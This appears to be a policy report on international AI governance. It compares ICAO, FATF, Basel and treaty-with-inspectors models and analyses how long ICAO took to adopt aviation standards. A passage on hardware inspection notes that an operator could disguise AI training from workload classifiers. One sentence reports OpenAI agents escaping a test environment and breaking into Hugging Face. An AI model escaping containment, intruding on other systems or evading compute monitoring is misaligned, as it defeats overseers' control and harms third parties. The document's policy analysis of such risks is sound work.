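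OpenAI cites aviation as a field where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. But ICAO requires its members to declare where their rules differ from its standards, while under OpenAI's plan a government could ignore a standard without telling anyone. This makes the standards easier to agree on but much less useful to a country worried about its neighbour's AI developers.

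### Who would accept American rules

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that governments should accept the companies' offer but change its terms. He thinks purely technical standards would spare the companies conflicting national rules while making them only look accountable. He calls a voluntary standard "only a suggestion" and wants governments to oversee the process, civil society to take part, and the results to be enforceable, as international standards on money laundering and banking are in practice.

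Wheeler would also extend the standards to how companies treat their competitors and customers, including whether application developers can connect to the companies' models and obtain computing power. Adding participants and subjects would slow the process, and speed is the main reason for starting with a small group. His demand for enforcement conflicts less with speed, because a government can make a narrow test binding in its own market, as Hassabis proposes for the later stage of his plan.

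Industry funding is a harder problem. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom have advised on or led AI work at American government agencies, compare it to the funding of credit rating agencies, which took money from the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools but keep all AI industry money away from the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Independent institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit money and model access for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

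Nguyen and colleagues expect even close allies such as the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body decide international standards, and propose reserving seats on it for allied governments. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Their call shows demand for common rules, but it does not mean they would accept rules written in the United States.

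The export controls of June showed that the United States can enforce a decision, but they also showed foreign customers how suddenly it can cut them off. Altman's forum would reward countries that follow its rules with access to the technology, and that reward is worth less if the United States can withdraw it for its own reasons. Trump has also dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", so partners cannot be sure that an American lead on safety would last.

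China is the largest gap in these plans. It is unclear why China would heed an American standards body, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. China also has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, two days after Hassabis published his framework. The founders include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. At the launch, Guterres said that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

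China's premier, Li Qiang, suggested WAICO in 2025, before the American proposals, so it is not simply a reaction to them. It is not yet a rival source of technical rules either. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes its aims only in general terms, as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. But a country left out of an American-led group can now turn to WAICO instead, and if WAICO later writes standards, developers could face two sets of rules.

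Supporters of a US-led start can reply that the US and China can deal with the worst dangers without joining the same organisation. In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed a channel for telling each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a channel would work better if both governments classified incidents the same way, and OpenAI's proposed severity levels could help with that. But an agreement on when to notify each other would still be much less than a common safety standard.

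The remaining countries may not have to choose a side. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's agreement about three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Governments in that position can compare what each side offers. The UN consultations suggest that many of them want help building their own capacity more than they want safety rules. Altman's promise of access to the technology partly meets that need, but a testing body designed for the American market gives them much less reason to join.

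## The case for other kinds of AI agreement

ICAO is one of more than 400 international organisations, and many of the newer ones work without a treaty. In a chapter of Microsoft's collection of case studies, the political scientist Julia Morse counts 66 treaty-based organisations in 1945 and 313 at the end of the Cold War. Their growth has stalled since then, while the number of informal bodies, which have no legal status and often no permanent staff, has more than doubled to nearly 150. Morse argues that an organisation's legal authority is a poor guide to its effect, though she does not rule out ICAO as a model for AI. Her best evidence comes from finance.

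### Rules without a treaty

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members send officials from finance ministries, central banks and sometimes police forces, who agree on recommendations and then evaluate one another's countries. No treaty obliges anyone to follow the recommendations, yet they have spread to about 200 economies.

Most of the pressure comes from banks. Three times a year the FATF publishes its grey and black lists of countries with weak controls, but it fines nobody. Foreign banks typically charge clients from a listed country more and delay their transactions. That country's own banks lose business, which gives them a reason to press their government for better laws. Morse, who has written a book about the lists, considers this pressure extremely effective.

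The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, relies more on national regulators. It sets standards, such as how much capital a bank should hold to absorb losses. Each member's regulator then writes the standards into its own rules and applies them to the banks it supervises. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee rewrote its standards without needing any parliament to ratify them, and published the new version, Basel III, in 2011.

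Those three years are longer than ICAO's official two, and governments still had to write the new standards into national rules. ICAO can also amend its annexes without ratification. Creating an AI body without a treaty would therefore save time in founding the organisation, but not necessarily in agreeing on standards. Morse sees a different advantage in informality, since governments revise standards more readily and accept closer monitoring when the standards are not legally binding.

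To copy the FATF, an AI body would need private firms that treat badly regulated countries with suspicion, as banks do. Cloud companies are the most likely candidates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes "know your customer" checks, borrowed from banking, in which a cloud provider establishes who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the computing power is for. A customer that one provider turns away could still split the work among several others.

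The firms would also need a motive. Morse warns that outsourced enforcement works only if the outsiders have a clear incentive to punish. A bank's regulator can fine it for handling illicit money, so the bank has good reason to be wary of a listed country. A hospital that buys a cheap AI model from a badly regulated developer faces no such fine, and it would bear very little of the harm if the model helped someone make a pathogen. Governments could create the motive by making buyers liable, but that would take national laws of the kind the FATF approach was meant to avoid.

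Informal bodies also tend to be clubs. Morse finds that they often work best among small groups of like-minded states, and that they can concentrate knowledge in rich countries. But rivals can belong to the same club. The United States and China are both members of the FATF and the Basel Committee.

### Several bodies at once

In Microsoft's foreword, Smith and Crampton argue more broadly against a single model. They argue that states were more willing to sign treaties when they created ICAO, at the end of the Second World War, than they are today. They expect a web of formal and informal institutions with overlapping tasks to govern AI. Morse suggests that one body could assess risks, another could set standards and address security threats, and a third could spread the technology.

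The attraction of separate bodies is that each could start when its own members were ready. Bodies can also strengthen each other. For instance, states have copied the FATF's recommendations on terrorist financing into UN Security Council resolutions, giving them legal weight that the FATF could not. But overlapping bodies can undercut each other's rules, and a government or company can choose whichever forum suits it. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in that choice.

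International efforts to govern AI already overlap. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, lists a UN advisory body in 2023, a Global Digital Compact that all member states adopted in 2024, and the scientific panel and Global Dialogue that the General Assembly established in August 2025. Tanner and colleagues point out that the G7 summit and the first session of the Dialogue fell within about six weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI governance as moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes. The UN's work has so far produced commitments, evidence and talks, but nothing a regulator could use to test a model.

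Morse advises picking a narrow subject to make more progress. States have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, but they have concluded 13 conventions and protocols against specific kinds of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to pass laws on terrorism but did not define the word. The General Assembly has been negotiating a comprehensive convention for more than 20 years. For AI, Morse would begin with the use of models to make biological weapons and leave military AI until later.

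The example is better evidence for agreements on narrow subjects than for agreements through informal bodies. The quick decision came from the UN Security Council, a formal body of 15 members whose decisions can bind all UN member states under the UN Charter.

### A treaty with inspectors

Pressure from banks and customers may be too weak for the worst risks. A government that expects a decisive military or economic advantage from AI will put up with a bad reputation, and Morse accepts that reputation may not be enough where states' interests diverge sharply. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no country can contain the risks of frontier AI alone. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of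 power and loss of control over AI as the main threats, and called for international agreements on making AI safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wants governments to license frontier AI.

Ansari summarises several plans that other people have drafted for the treaty itself. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ramiah and colleagues would register AI chips and build in a cap on the number of operations they can perform. Scholefield and colleagues want a conditional safety treaty whose members verify each other's compliance.

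These plans are modelled on arms control. IAEA inspectors audit a country's nuclear material, visit its sites, watch them by remote video and analyse samples to detect whether anyone has diverted material from civilian use to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work at chemical plants that its member states declare. States without nuclear weapons accepted the IAEA's intrusive monitoring partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

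AI inspectors would mostly look at computing power. Training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialised chips, which draw a lot of electricity and come from very few manufacturers. Inspectors could find the chips, count them and estimate how much computing they had done. They could not do the same with an algorithm or a copied file of model parameters.

Suppose a state declares that a new data centre runs climate simulations, and its rivals suspect that it is training a frontier model there. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware-level controls gives a good idea of how far inspectors would get:

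- Infrared images can reveal a data centre that nobody declared, and the electricity meter gives a rough figure for the computing done inside. But climate simulation also draws heavy, steady power, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.
- A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. They cover only that provider, and a government's own data centre may have no such records.
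- Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers achieved this with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.
- A meter built into each chip could count its operations directly. One design would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. No working prototype exists.

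A treaty would need the meter more than anything else. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. Even if the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari published the survey, inspectors could not have used the meter until some time between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and requiring the meter is possible only because there are so few manufacturers.

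Ansari does not think the meter has to be tamper-proof. As with nuclear safeguards, it may be enough that inspectors can see when someone has interfered with it. That is technically easier to achieve, but the other governments must then decide how to respond. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 for refusing a special inspection, and the Council took no significant punitive action for years.

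Even with better chips, counting operations would show how much computing someone did but very little about what the resulting model can do. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. No one could have predicted this from a perfect record of the chips behind those agents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models as well. Inspectors would then have to test the models, which raises the problem of company secrets that led Trager and colleagues to prefer national regulators.

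The political limits are as serious as the technical ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them examine the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international organisation that would control the raw materials and monopolise all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

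Critics in the review add that AI has many ordinary uses, is hard to detect, comes largely from private developers, and changes quickly and unpredictably. They also say that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to know which policies worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. The precedent is discouraging on speed, because the IAEA opened 12 years after the first atomic bombs, and its safeguards became mandatory under the NPT only in 1970, 13 years after that.

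### The American refusal

The United States rejects both the treaty and the global standards body. France convened the Security Council's September meeting, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American statement. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official text as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He also told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a new global structure, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

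Kratsios had given fuller reasons before. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (Space Daily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September 2025 he had put more weight on sovereignty, promising to safeguard the independence of nations and to make American AI "the global gold standard" (quoted critically in Nonzero, *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*). President Trump was blunter at the General Assembly the day before the Council met. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

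These objections apply more to an inspectorate than to a copy of ICAO, whose members can file differences from its standards. The bureaucracy argument applies to ICAO only if its procedures hold technology back. Concern for sovereignty can also support international rules, because national rules alone do not keep out dangerous models from abroad.

The administration does not reject all oversight. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the executive order of 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later as a shift to a more cautious domestic policy. Washington might accept an American-led standards group, of the kind the AI companies want, even though it opposes a UN agency.

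Other permanent members of the Council set different conditions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "banding together" in a clique that forces countries to take sides, and argued that each country should choose its own AI technology. According to 尚 and 谭's report for Xinhua's Chinese service, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to decide on controls nationally and any dialogue to be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. An international body would need the consent of nearly everyone to satisfy Russia and would need to produce common rules soon to satisfy Britain. ICAO tries to do both, which is one reason its record on speed matters.

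### What a declaration leaves out

Governments that cannot agree on an institution can still sign a declaration. For example, a group of governments and AI companies could promise to alert each other to serious incidents and to allow outside testing where appropriate, without setting deadlines or common limits on risk.

Such a declaration would be informal, like the FATF's recommendations, but would otherwise have little in common with them. FATF assessors check countries against stated requirements and publish the results. The promise about testing would let each signatory decide when testing is appropriate, so an assessor could rarely find that a signatory had broken it. The shared alerts could be more useful, particularly if the signatories agreed on which incidents count as serious.

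### Where the views part

People who favour an ICAO for AI, an American-led group, a financial model, an inspectorate or no global body at all disagree partly about values, such as how much sovereignty to give up for safety. But they also make different assumptions about four matters of fact, and ICAO's history offers evidence on each:

- Is delay inherent in a body that seeks consensus? If it is, an informal body that also waits for agreement would be slow too, and the case for a small group gets stronger. If ICAO's delays come mainly from its calendar and working habits, an AI body could choose different ones.
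- Does a common standard need a lead regulator, meaning a national or regional authority whose rules others copy? Morse links the success of ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF directly to support from countries like the United States. If she is right, a global AI body would struggle against American opposition, however well its founders designed it.
- What makes a hazard tractable? Morse and Amodei both expect states to agree first on biological weapons. It may be enough that everyone fears the same outcome, or states may also need a known remedy that they can write into a rule.
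- Can anyone inspect AI as regulators inspect aircraft and airlines? The IAIO's assessors, Hassabis's testers and a treaty's inspectors would all have to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and a blacklist modelled on the FATF's would depend on the same judgement.

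## How long ICAO took over new technologies

The gap between ICAO's rules and those of the United States has varied so much that each technology has to be dated separately. ICAO's requirement for collision-avoidance equipment on large airliners took effect on 1 January 2003, fourteen years after the United States had made its own rule. People who think a consensus-based body would be too slow for AI can cite that delay, but ICAO also adopted a standard for better terrain warnings a year before the United States did.

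The table gives four dates for each technology: its first operational use, a binding national or regional rule, the ICAO Council's vote, and the date from which the Standard applied. Where a Standard allows extra years for fitting equipment, the applicability date is the end of those years. The last three columns give intervals in years, and a minus sign means that ICAO acted first.

| Standard | First operational use | National or regional rule | ICAO adoption | ICAO applicability | First use to ICAO applicability | National rule to ICAO adoption | ICAO adoption to applicability |
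|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning, new aircraft | by 1974 | Dec 1974 (US) | Dec 1977 | Jul 1979 | at least 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ground proximity warning, older aircraft | by 1974 | Dec 1974 (US) | Mar 1995 | Jan 1999 | at least 24 | 20.2 | 3.8 |
| Airborne collision avoidance | 1988 (prototypes) | Jan 1989 (US) | 1996 | Jan 2003 | about 15 | 7 to 8 | 6 to 7 |
| Satellite navigation | about 1993 | none comparable | Mar 2001 | Nov 2001 | about 8 | n/a | 0.6 |
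| Remotely piloted aircraft, operations | about 1990 | 2002 (Australia) | Mar 2024 | Nov 2026 | about 37 | about 22 | 2.7 |
| Aircraft tracking | about 1995 | Dec 2015 (EU) | Nov 2015 | Nov 2018 | about 23 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft | 1991 | Mar 2019 (US) | Feb 2016 | Apr 2016 | about 25 | −3.0 | 0.1 |

The ICAO entries in the table are mostly firm because each annex includes a history of its amendments. For example, ICAO's *Annex 10, Aeronautical Telecommunications, Volume I, Radio Navigation Aids* (2018) lists the adoption, effective and applicability dates of its amendments since 1949.

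The other columns offer weaker comparisons. The United States began approving GPS receivers for instrument flight in about 1993 but did not require them, so there is no national mandate for satellite navigation to compare. The table's first civil use of remotely piloted aircraft is crop spraying by small helicopters in Japan, which has little in common with the flights ICAO regulated in 2024.

### Collision avoidance

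An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) picks up the transponder signals of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one of them becomes a threat. It works without ground equipment, so it still protects an aircraft when air traffic control makes a mistake. The American version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II.

The United States and ICAO both began serious work on collision avoidance in 1981. In June, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that the agency would develop TCAS. That same year, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission set up a panel to draft collision avoidance standards, according to Uniting Aviation's *The evolution of the Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*. With the panel's help, ICAO published its first circular on the subject in 1985.

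An accident then pushed the Americans ahead. In August 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over the Los Angeles suburb of Cerritos, killing 82 people. The FAA announced a year later that it intended to make TCAS II compulsory, and in December 1987 Congress required it by law. The FAA's rule followed on 10 January 1989. In it, the FAA (1989) reported telling Congress that certifying the equipment within 18 months would be "extremely difficult", because manufacturers' designs differed and many airlines, flying many types of aircraft, wanted approval at once. The deadline for aircraft with more than 30 passengers eventually became 30 December 1993.

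ICAO organised a worldwide trial of the airborne collision avoidance system in the late 1980s, and its panel took part in the final evaluation in the early 1990s. According to ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003), ICAO gave states a set of safety objectives in 1993. It accepted that the equipment could not prevent every collision and might even cause some, but expected it to reduce the risk significantly if enough aircraft carried transponders.

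The Council adopted technical standards in March 1995, and they applied from that November. They specified how manufacturers' equipment should work but did not require airlines to carry it. That requirement came in an amendment to another annex. ICAO dates the amendment to November 1996, though the Council had probably voted on it that spring. Turbine-engined aircraft in international commercial service over 15,000 kg or with more than 30 passengers had to carry the equipment by 1 January 2003. Those over 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passengers had until 2005.

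On 12 November 1996 a Saudi airliner and a Kazakh cargo aircraft collided near Delhi, killing 349 people. Neither aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, and ICAO's new rule would not have required one for another six years.

ICAO used some of the extra time to improve the equipment. Its panel had found that ACAS transmissions disturbed air traffic radar around major airports beyond acceptable limits. Between 1993 and 1997 the panel worked on how the system tracked other aircraft and chose manoeuvres, and ICAO added the result, Version 7, to its standards in November 1998. American airlines had already installed earlier versions, so they had protection years before everyone else. Their aircraft supplied much of the experience that made Version 7 better.

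Before 2003, no ICAO provision told pilots to obey ACAS if a controller gave the opposite instruction. ICAO had warned against manoeuvring the opposite way in 1997, but only in training material, which is not binding. In January 2001 two ACAS-equipped aircraft nearly collided over Japan, and in July 2002 two others did collide over southern Germany, killing 71 people. In both cases, one crew had followed the controller instead of ACAS. ICAO circulated proposals to states in 2002, and they won wide support (ICAO 2003). In March 2003 the Council adopted a Standard on what airlines' operating manuals must say. In May, ten months after the collision and more than two years after the near miss, ICAO changed the pilots' procedures to put ACAS first.

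### Remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO's Air Navigation Commission set up a study group on unmanned aircraft in 2007. ICAO had its first provisions on them five years later. These were short and mainly required a state's permission before a remotely piloted aircraft crossed its border. A full panel replaced the study group in 2014.

For example, if a pilot in Ireland flies a cargo aircraft from Portugal to Morocco over a satellite link, Moroccan authorities need to know who licensed the pilot, whether anyone has certified the control station in Ireland as well as the aircraft, and what the aircraft will do if the link fails. With nobody on board to watch for other aircraft, it also needs another way to avoid them. Rules written for a pilot in a cockpit cover very little of this, and settling these questions affects most of ICAO's annexes.

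ICAO chose to fit remotely piloted aircraft into its existing system. An international flight by one would need the same three documents as a conventional flight: a pilot's licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator's certificate. ICAO dealt with the licence first. The airworthiness standards, which also cover the control stations, took effect in July 2021, but Freight News reported that they would apply only from 26 November 2026.

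The operator's certificate came last. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* reports that about 15 ICAO panels and other expert groups took part in the consultation, which had eight rounds. The Council adopted the new part of the annex on 18 March 2024. It became effective on 22 July 2024 and applicable on 26 November 2026, according to standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*, a catalogue of aviation standards. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gives the same applicability date. Adoption came 17 years after the study group, and by early December 2026 the standards had applied for less than two weeks.

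Even then the work was unfinished. ICAO described the 2024 vote as putting "the basic building blocks" of a regulatory framework in place.

Most of the national and regional regulators that seem far quicker than ICAO were regulating different kinds of flight. Australia made rules for unmanned aircraft in 2002, and the United States made rules for small drones in 2016. The European Union's common rules applied from the end of 2020. These rules mostly cover drones that stay within one country, often within sight of the pilot, whereas ICAO's standards cover international flights in controlled airspace and at controlled airports.

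Large civil drones still rarely cross borders, so it is hard to say how much harm ICAO did by taking 19 years. The lack of an agreed rule may be one reason they rarely cross borders.

### Where the years went

ICAO's deadline for airlines to fit collision avoidance equipment came nine years after the American one. The United States gave its airlines five years to fit the equipment and ICAO gave airlines elsewhere about six, which accounts for only about one year of the gap. The rest arose because ICAO decided to require the equipment about eight years later than the United States did.

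That earlier period was spent partly on waiting for the technology to mature and partly on expert drafting, and the two are hard to separate because the panel wrote while others tested. For remotely piloted aircraft, drafting seems to account for more of the time. The aircraft could fly long before 2007, but experts had to work out how they would behave among airliners, and each group's answer depended on those of several others.

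Consultation with states takes much less time than either. A recent amendment for ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system, shows how long the formal steps take on their own. The Commission reviewed the proposal on 5 March 2020, and ICAO gave states until 8 October to comment. The Council adopted the amendment on 7 March 2022, and it applied from 3 November, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). These steps took two years and eight months, somewhat more than the official two years.

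Satellite navigation moved at a similar pace once a draft existed. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Manual* (2003) recounts that the expert panel met in April 1999 and then finished checking that the requirements in its first package of standards worked as written. The standards applied from November 2001, two and a half years after the meeting. Pilots were already using satellite navigation by then. ICAO itself had approved approach procedures for basic satellite receivers in May 1998, almost three years before the Council adopted standards for the signals those receivers used.

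*ICAO SARP Development 101* (2016), an article in InterPilot, the journal of the international airline pilots' federation, also describes the expert phase as the slow one. An issue may take years to be ready for a draft amendment. Once a proposal reaches the Commission's final review, any major change would send it through the entire process again. That gives every interested group a reason to settle its objections in the panel, before the official two years begin.

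The period for fitting equipment could be much shorter for AI, because a developer can run a new safety test on a model without the kind of interruption an airline faces when it takes an aircraft out of service to refit it. This would not shorten the expert phase, because someone still has to show that a test measures the danger it is meant to measure.

### Did consensus cause the delay?

The FAA can make a rule without the agreement of 192 other governments. If consensus were the main cause of ICAO's delays, the FAA should be much quicker to regulate the same technology.

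ICAO's formal procedure takes about as long as the FAA's. The FAA proposed a new generation of terrain-warning equipment in August 1998, issued the final rule in March 2000 and made it effective in March 2001. That took two years and seven months, compared with ICAO's two years and eight months for ACAS X. The FAA needs nobody's consent to make a rule, but it still has to consider objections, which took up part of this time. Its *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) reports more than 200 comments and a further 254 form letters from parachutists, who objected to paying for terrain warnings in aircraft that circle their home airfield in good weather. The FAA agreed and exempted these aircraft.

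ICAO was even ahead of the FAA in requiring forward-looking ground proximity warning systems (GPWS). The older GPWS sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground, while the newer equipment also warns of terrain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, because its older GPWS gave the warning too late. According to ICAO, its Council added the forward-looking function to its requirements on 15 March 1999, a year before the FAA's final rule but seven months after the FAA's proposal.

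The United States also acted after ICAO in requiring collision avoidance systems on cargo aircraft. Its 1989 rule applied based on the number of passenger seats, so it left out aircraft that carried only freight. ICAO's 1996 rule covered any turbine-engined aircraft above a certain weight. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* (2003) extended the US requirement to cargo aircraft. Its main requirements took effect in January 2005, two years after ICAO's deadline for the largest aircraft. The FAA listed ICAO's recommendation and a petition from cargo pilots among its reasons.

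A single regulator can also be slow because it misjudges a hazard. In 1978 the FAA left smaller airlines' turboprops out of its GPWS rules because it believed these aircraft could recover more easily from an altitude mistake. Accident studies later found that they also flew into the ground, and that GPWS could have prevented many of those crashes. The FAA extended the rules to these aircraft in 1992, a 14-year delay that no foreign government had caused.

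This evidence does not rule out consensus as a cause of delay. The best evidence that consensus slowed ICAO is the history of the first GPWS standard, because the United States had already shown that the equipment could work across a whole fleet. In December 1974 the FAA required major US airlines to install GPWS on their large turbine-powered aircraft, including aircraft already in service, by 1 December 1975. Technical problems persisted, the airlines' trade association asked for more time, and the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* created a procedure for extensions. All the major airlines had complied by the end of 1976.

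ICAO's Council adopted its own Standard on ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) on 15 December 1977. *Annex 6, Part I, Amendment 12* (1977) required GPWS only on large turbine-engined aircraft whose individual certificates of airworthiness were dated 1 July 1979 or later. For older aircraft, GPWS remained a Recommended Practice until ICAO made it compulsory on 1 January 1999. An airline could therefore have flown a jet built in 1978 on international routes for 20 years without GPWS, and its government would not have had to file a difference.

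American airlines had equipped their existing aircraft two decades before ICAO's deadline, so immature technology cannot explain those 20 years. The amendment gives no reason for treating old aircraft differently. The most likely reason is cost, because fitting equipment to an old aircraft is expensive and many governments owned the airline that would have had to pay. ICAO wants those governments to apply its rules, so it had good reason to spare them the expense.

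The need for consensus seems to have weakened ICAO's requirements more than it slowed the process of setting them. An AI standards body under similar pressure might agree fairly soon to require tests for future models, but only recommend them for models already on sale.

The eight years ICAO spent on collision avoidance are harder to judge. Its panel had real defects to fix, but the FAA knew about many of the same uncertainties and went ahead. Nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the delay came from experts who thought the equipment was not ready or from governments whose airlines did not want to buy it.

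### What changes with the dates and the cases

The lag for collision avoidance can be measured accurately in several ways, depending on where the count starts and ends. ICAO's carriage deadline came 22 years after its first panel, 15 years after the first prototypes entered service, 14 after the American rule, nine after the American deadline and about six after ICAO's own amendment. If the count ends instead at the technical standards of March 1995, which gave manufacturers an international specification, the lag is about six years from the American rule.

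The right interval to use depends on the question. Passengers are exposed to a hazard until airlines have the equipment, so the long interval from first use to applicability is the best measure of their risk. It is a poor measure of ICAO's efficiency, because for several of those years there was nothing fit to standardise. The interval between a national rule and ICAO's adoption measures efficiency better, provided the two rules cover the same thing. They do not for remotely piloted aircraft, so the 22 years in the table is weak evidence of ICAO's efficiency.

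Aircraft tracking and lithium batteries show that measuring ICAO's delay from a technology's first use can be misleading. Airlines could report positions by satellite from about 1995, so by that measure ICAO's tracking standard was 23 years late. But hardly anyone was asking for a worldwide rule until flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, and the Council adopted one 20 months later. Counting from when governments recognised a problem makes ICAO look responsive, but it leaves out the years in which they should perhaps have recognised it.

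The choice of cases matters as much. Collision avoidance and remotely piloted aircraft are well known partly because they took so long. Most of ICAO's work is routine revision, and the Council can do a lot of it at once. In a single session in early 2024, it amended 15 of the 19 annexes, according to International Airport Review's *ICAO adopts new standards for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (2024). A random sample of amendments would probably show much shorter times than the table does. On the other hand, the table cannot include technologies that ICAO never standardised, however long their users have been waiting, because they have no end date.

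Even ICAO's shorter delays would be a problem for AI. ICAO adopted its first GPWS Standard three years after the American rule. It extended the requirement to smaller turbine-engined aircraft in March 1995, three years after the FAA did so in March 1992. If the capacity of AI agents for software tasks keeps doubling every four to seven months, as the UN's scientific panel reported, it will grow at least 35-fold in three years. A standard adopted three years after a national rule would describe models that most developers had stopped using.

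### The microwave landing system

ICAO has also made the opposite mistake. Since the 1940s, pilots landing in poor visibility have relied on the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams mark a single straight path to the runway. Buildings and hills can distort the beams by reflecting them. By the 1970s engineers had a replacement, the microwave landing system (MLS), which was less sensitive to its surroundings and could guide aircraft along several paths, including curved ones.

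Several countries had competing designs, and an international airport could not reasonably install them all. In April 1978, two months after the first GPS satellite went into orbit, an ICAO meeting chose the design that the United States and Australia supported over a British rival. ICAO had a good reason to standardise early, because an aircraft from any country has to be able to use the equipment at any airport.

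The Council added information on MLS to Annex 10 in December 1979 and expanded it in 1982. In March 1987 it adopted a plan for the transition from ILS to MLS that would have made MLS the standard landing aid at international airports by 1998. The plan came with protection dates, which are ICAO's promise that a system will remain a standard until a given year, so that airlines and airports can buy it without fear that it will soon be useless.

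Few bought the microwave landing system (MLS). The existing instrument landing system (ILS) kept improving, and by the early 1990s satellite navigation seemed likely to guide aircraft almost anywhere without a separate installation for every runway. The United States, which had done more than anyone to promote MLS, stopped developing it in 1994. In March 1996 ICAO's Council voted to replace the plan to move everyone to MLS with a looser strategy that allowed for several landing aids. The same amendment finalised the technical standards for MLS, after 16 years.

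The prospect of cheaper satellite navigation was enough to stop airports and airlines from investing in MLS, even though ICAO had no standards for satellite navigation until 2001 and ILS still guides most landings in poor visibility. MLS did find some users, and in 2009 ICAO corrected safety issues that had come up while they were certifying it for landings in the worst visibility.

The specification did limited harm. It gave manufacturers a common design, and states that had no use for MLS could ignore it. The transition plan was riskier because it committed the whole industry to abandoning a working system by a fixed date in favour of one that few airports had tried. AI standard-setters could make the same error by requiring every country to build its regulator around one test or one computing threshold. Publishing the test for voluntary use would be much less risky, but it would not protect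 anyone from a developer who declined to use it.

Protection dates are only a partial remedy, because ICAO can extend them as they approach. It moved the date for the instrument landing system (ILS) from 1975 to 1985 and then to 1995. Partly because of this, airports still had a reliable system when the microwave landing system (MLS) failed to replace it. For AI, the protection period would have to be far shorter, perhaps a year or two, but developers would at least know how long a given test would count.

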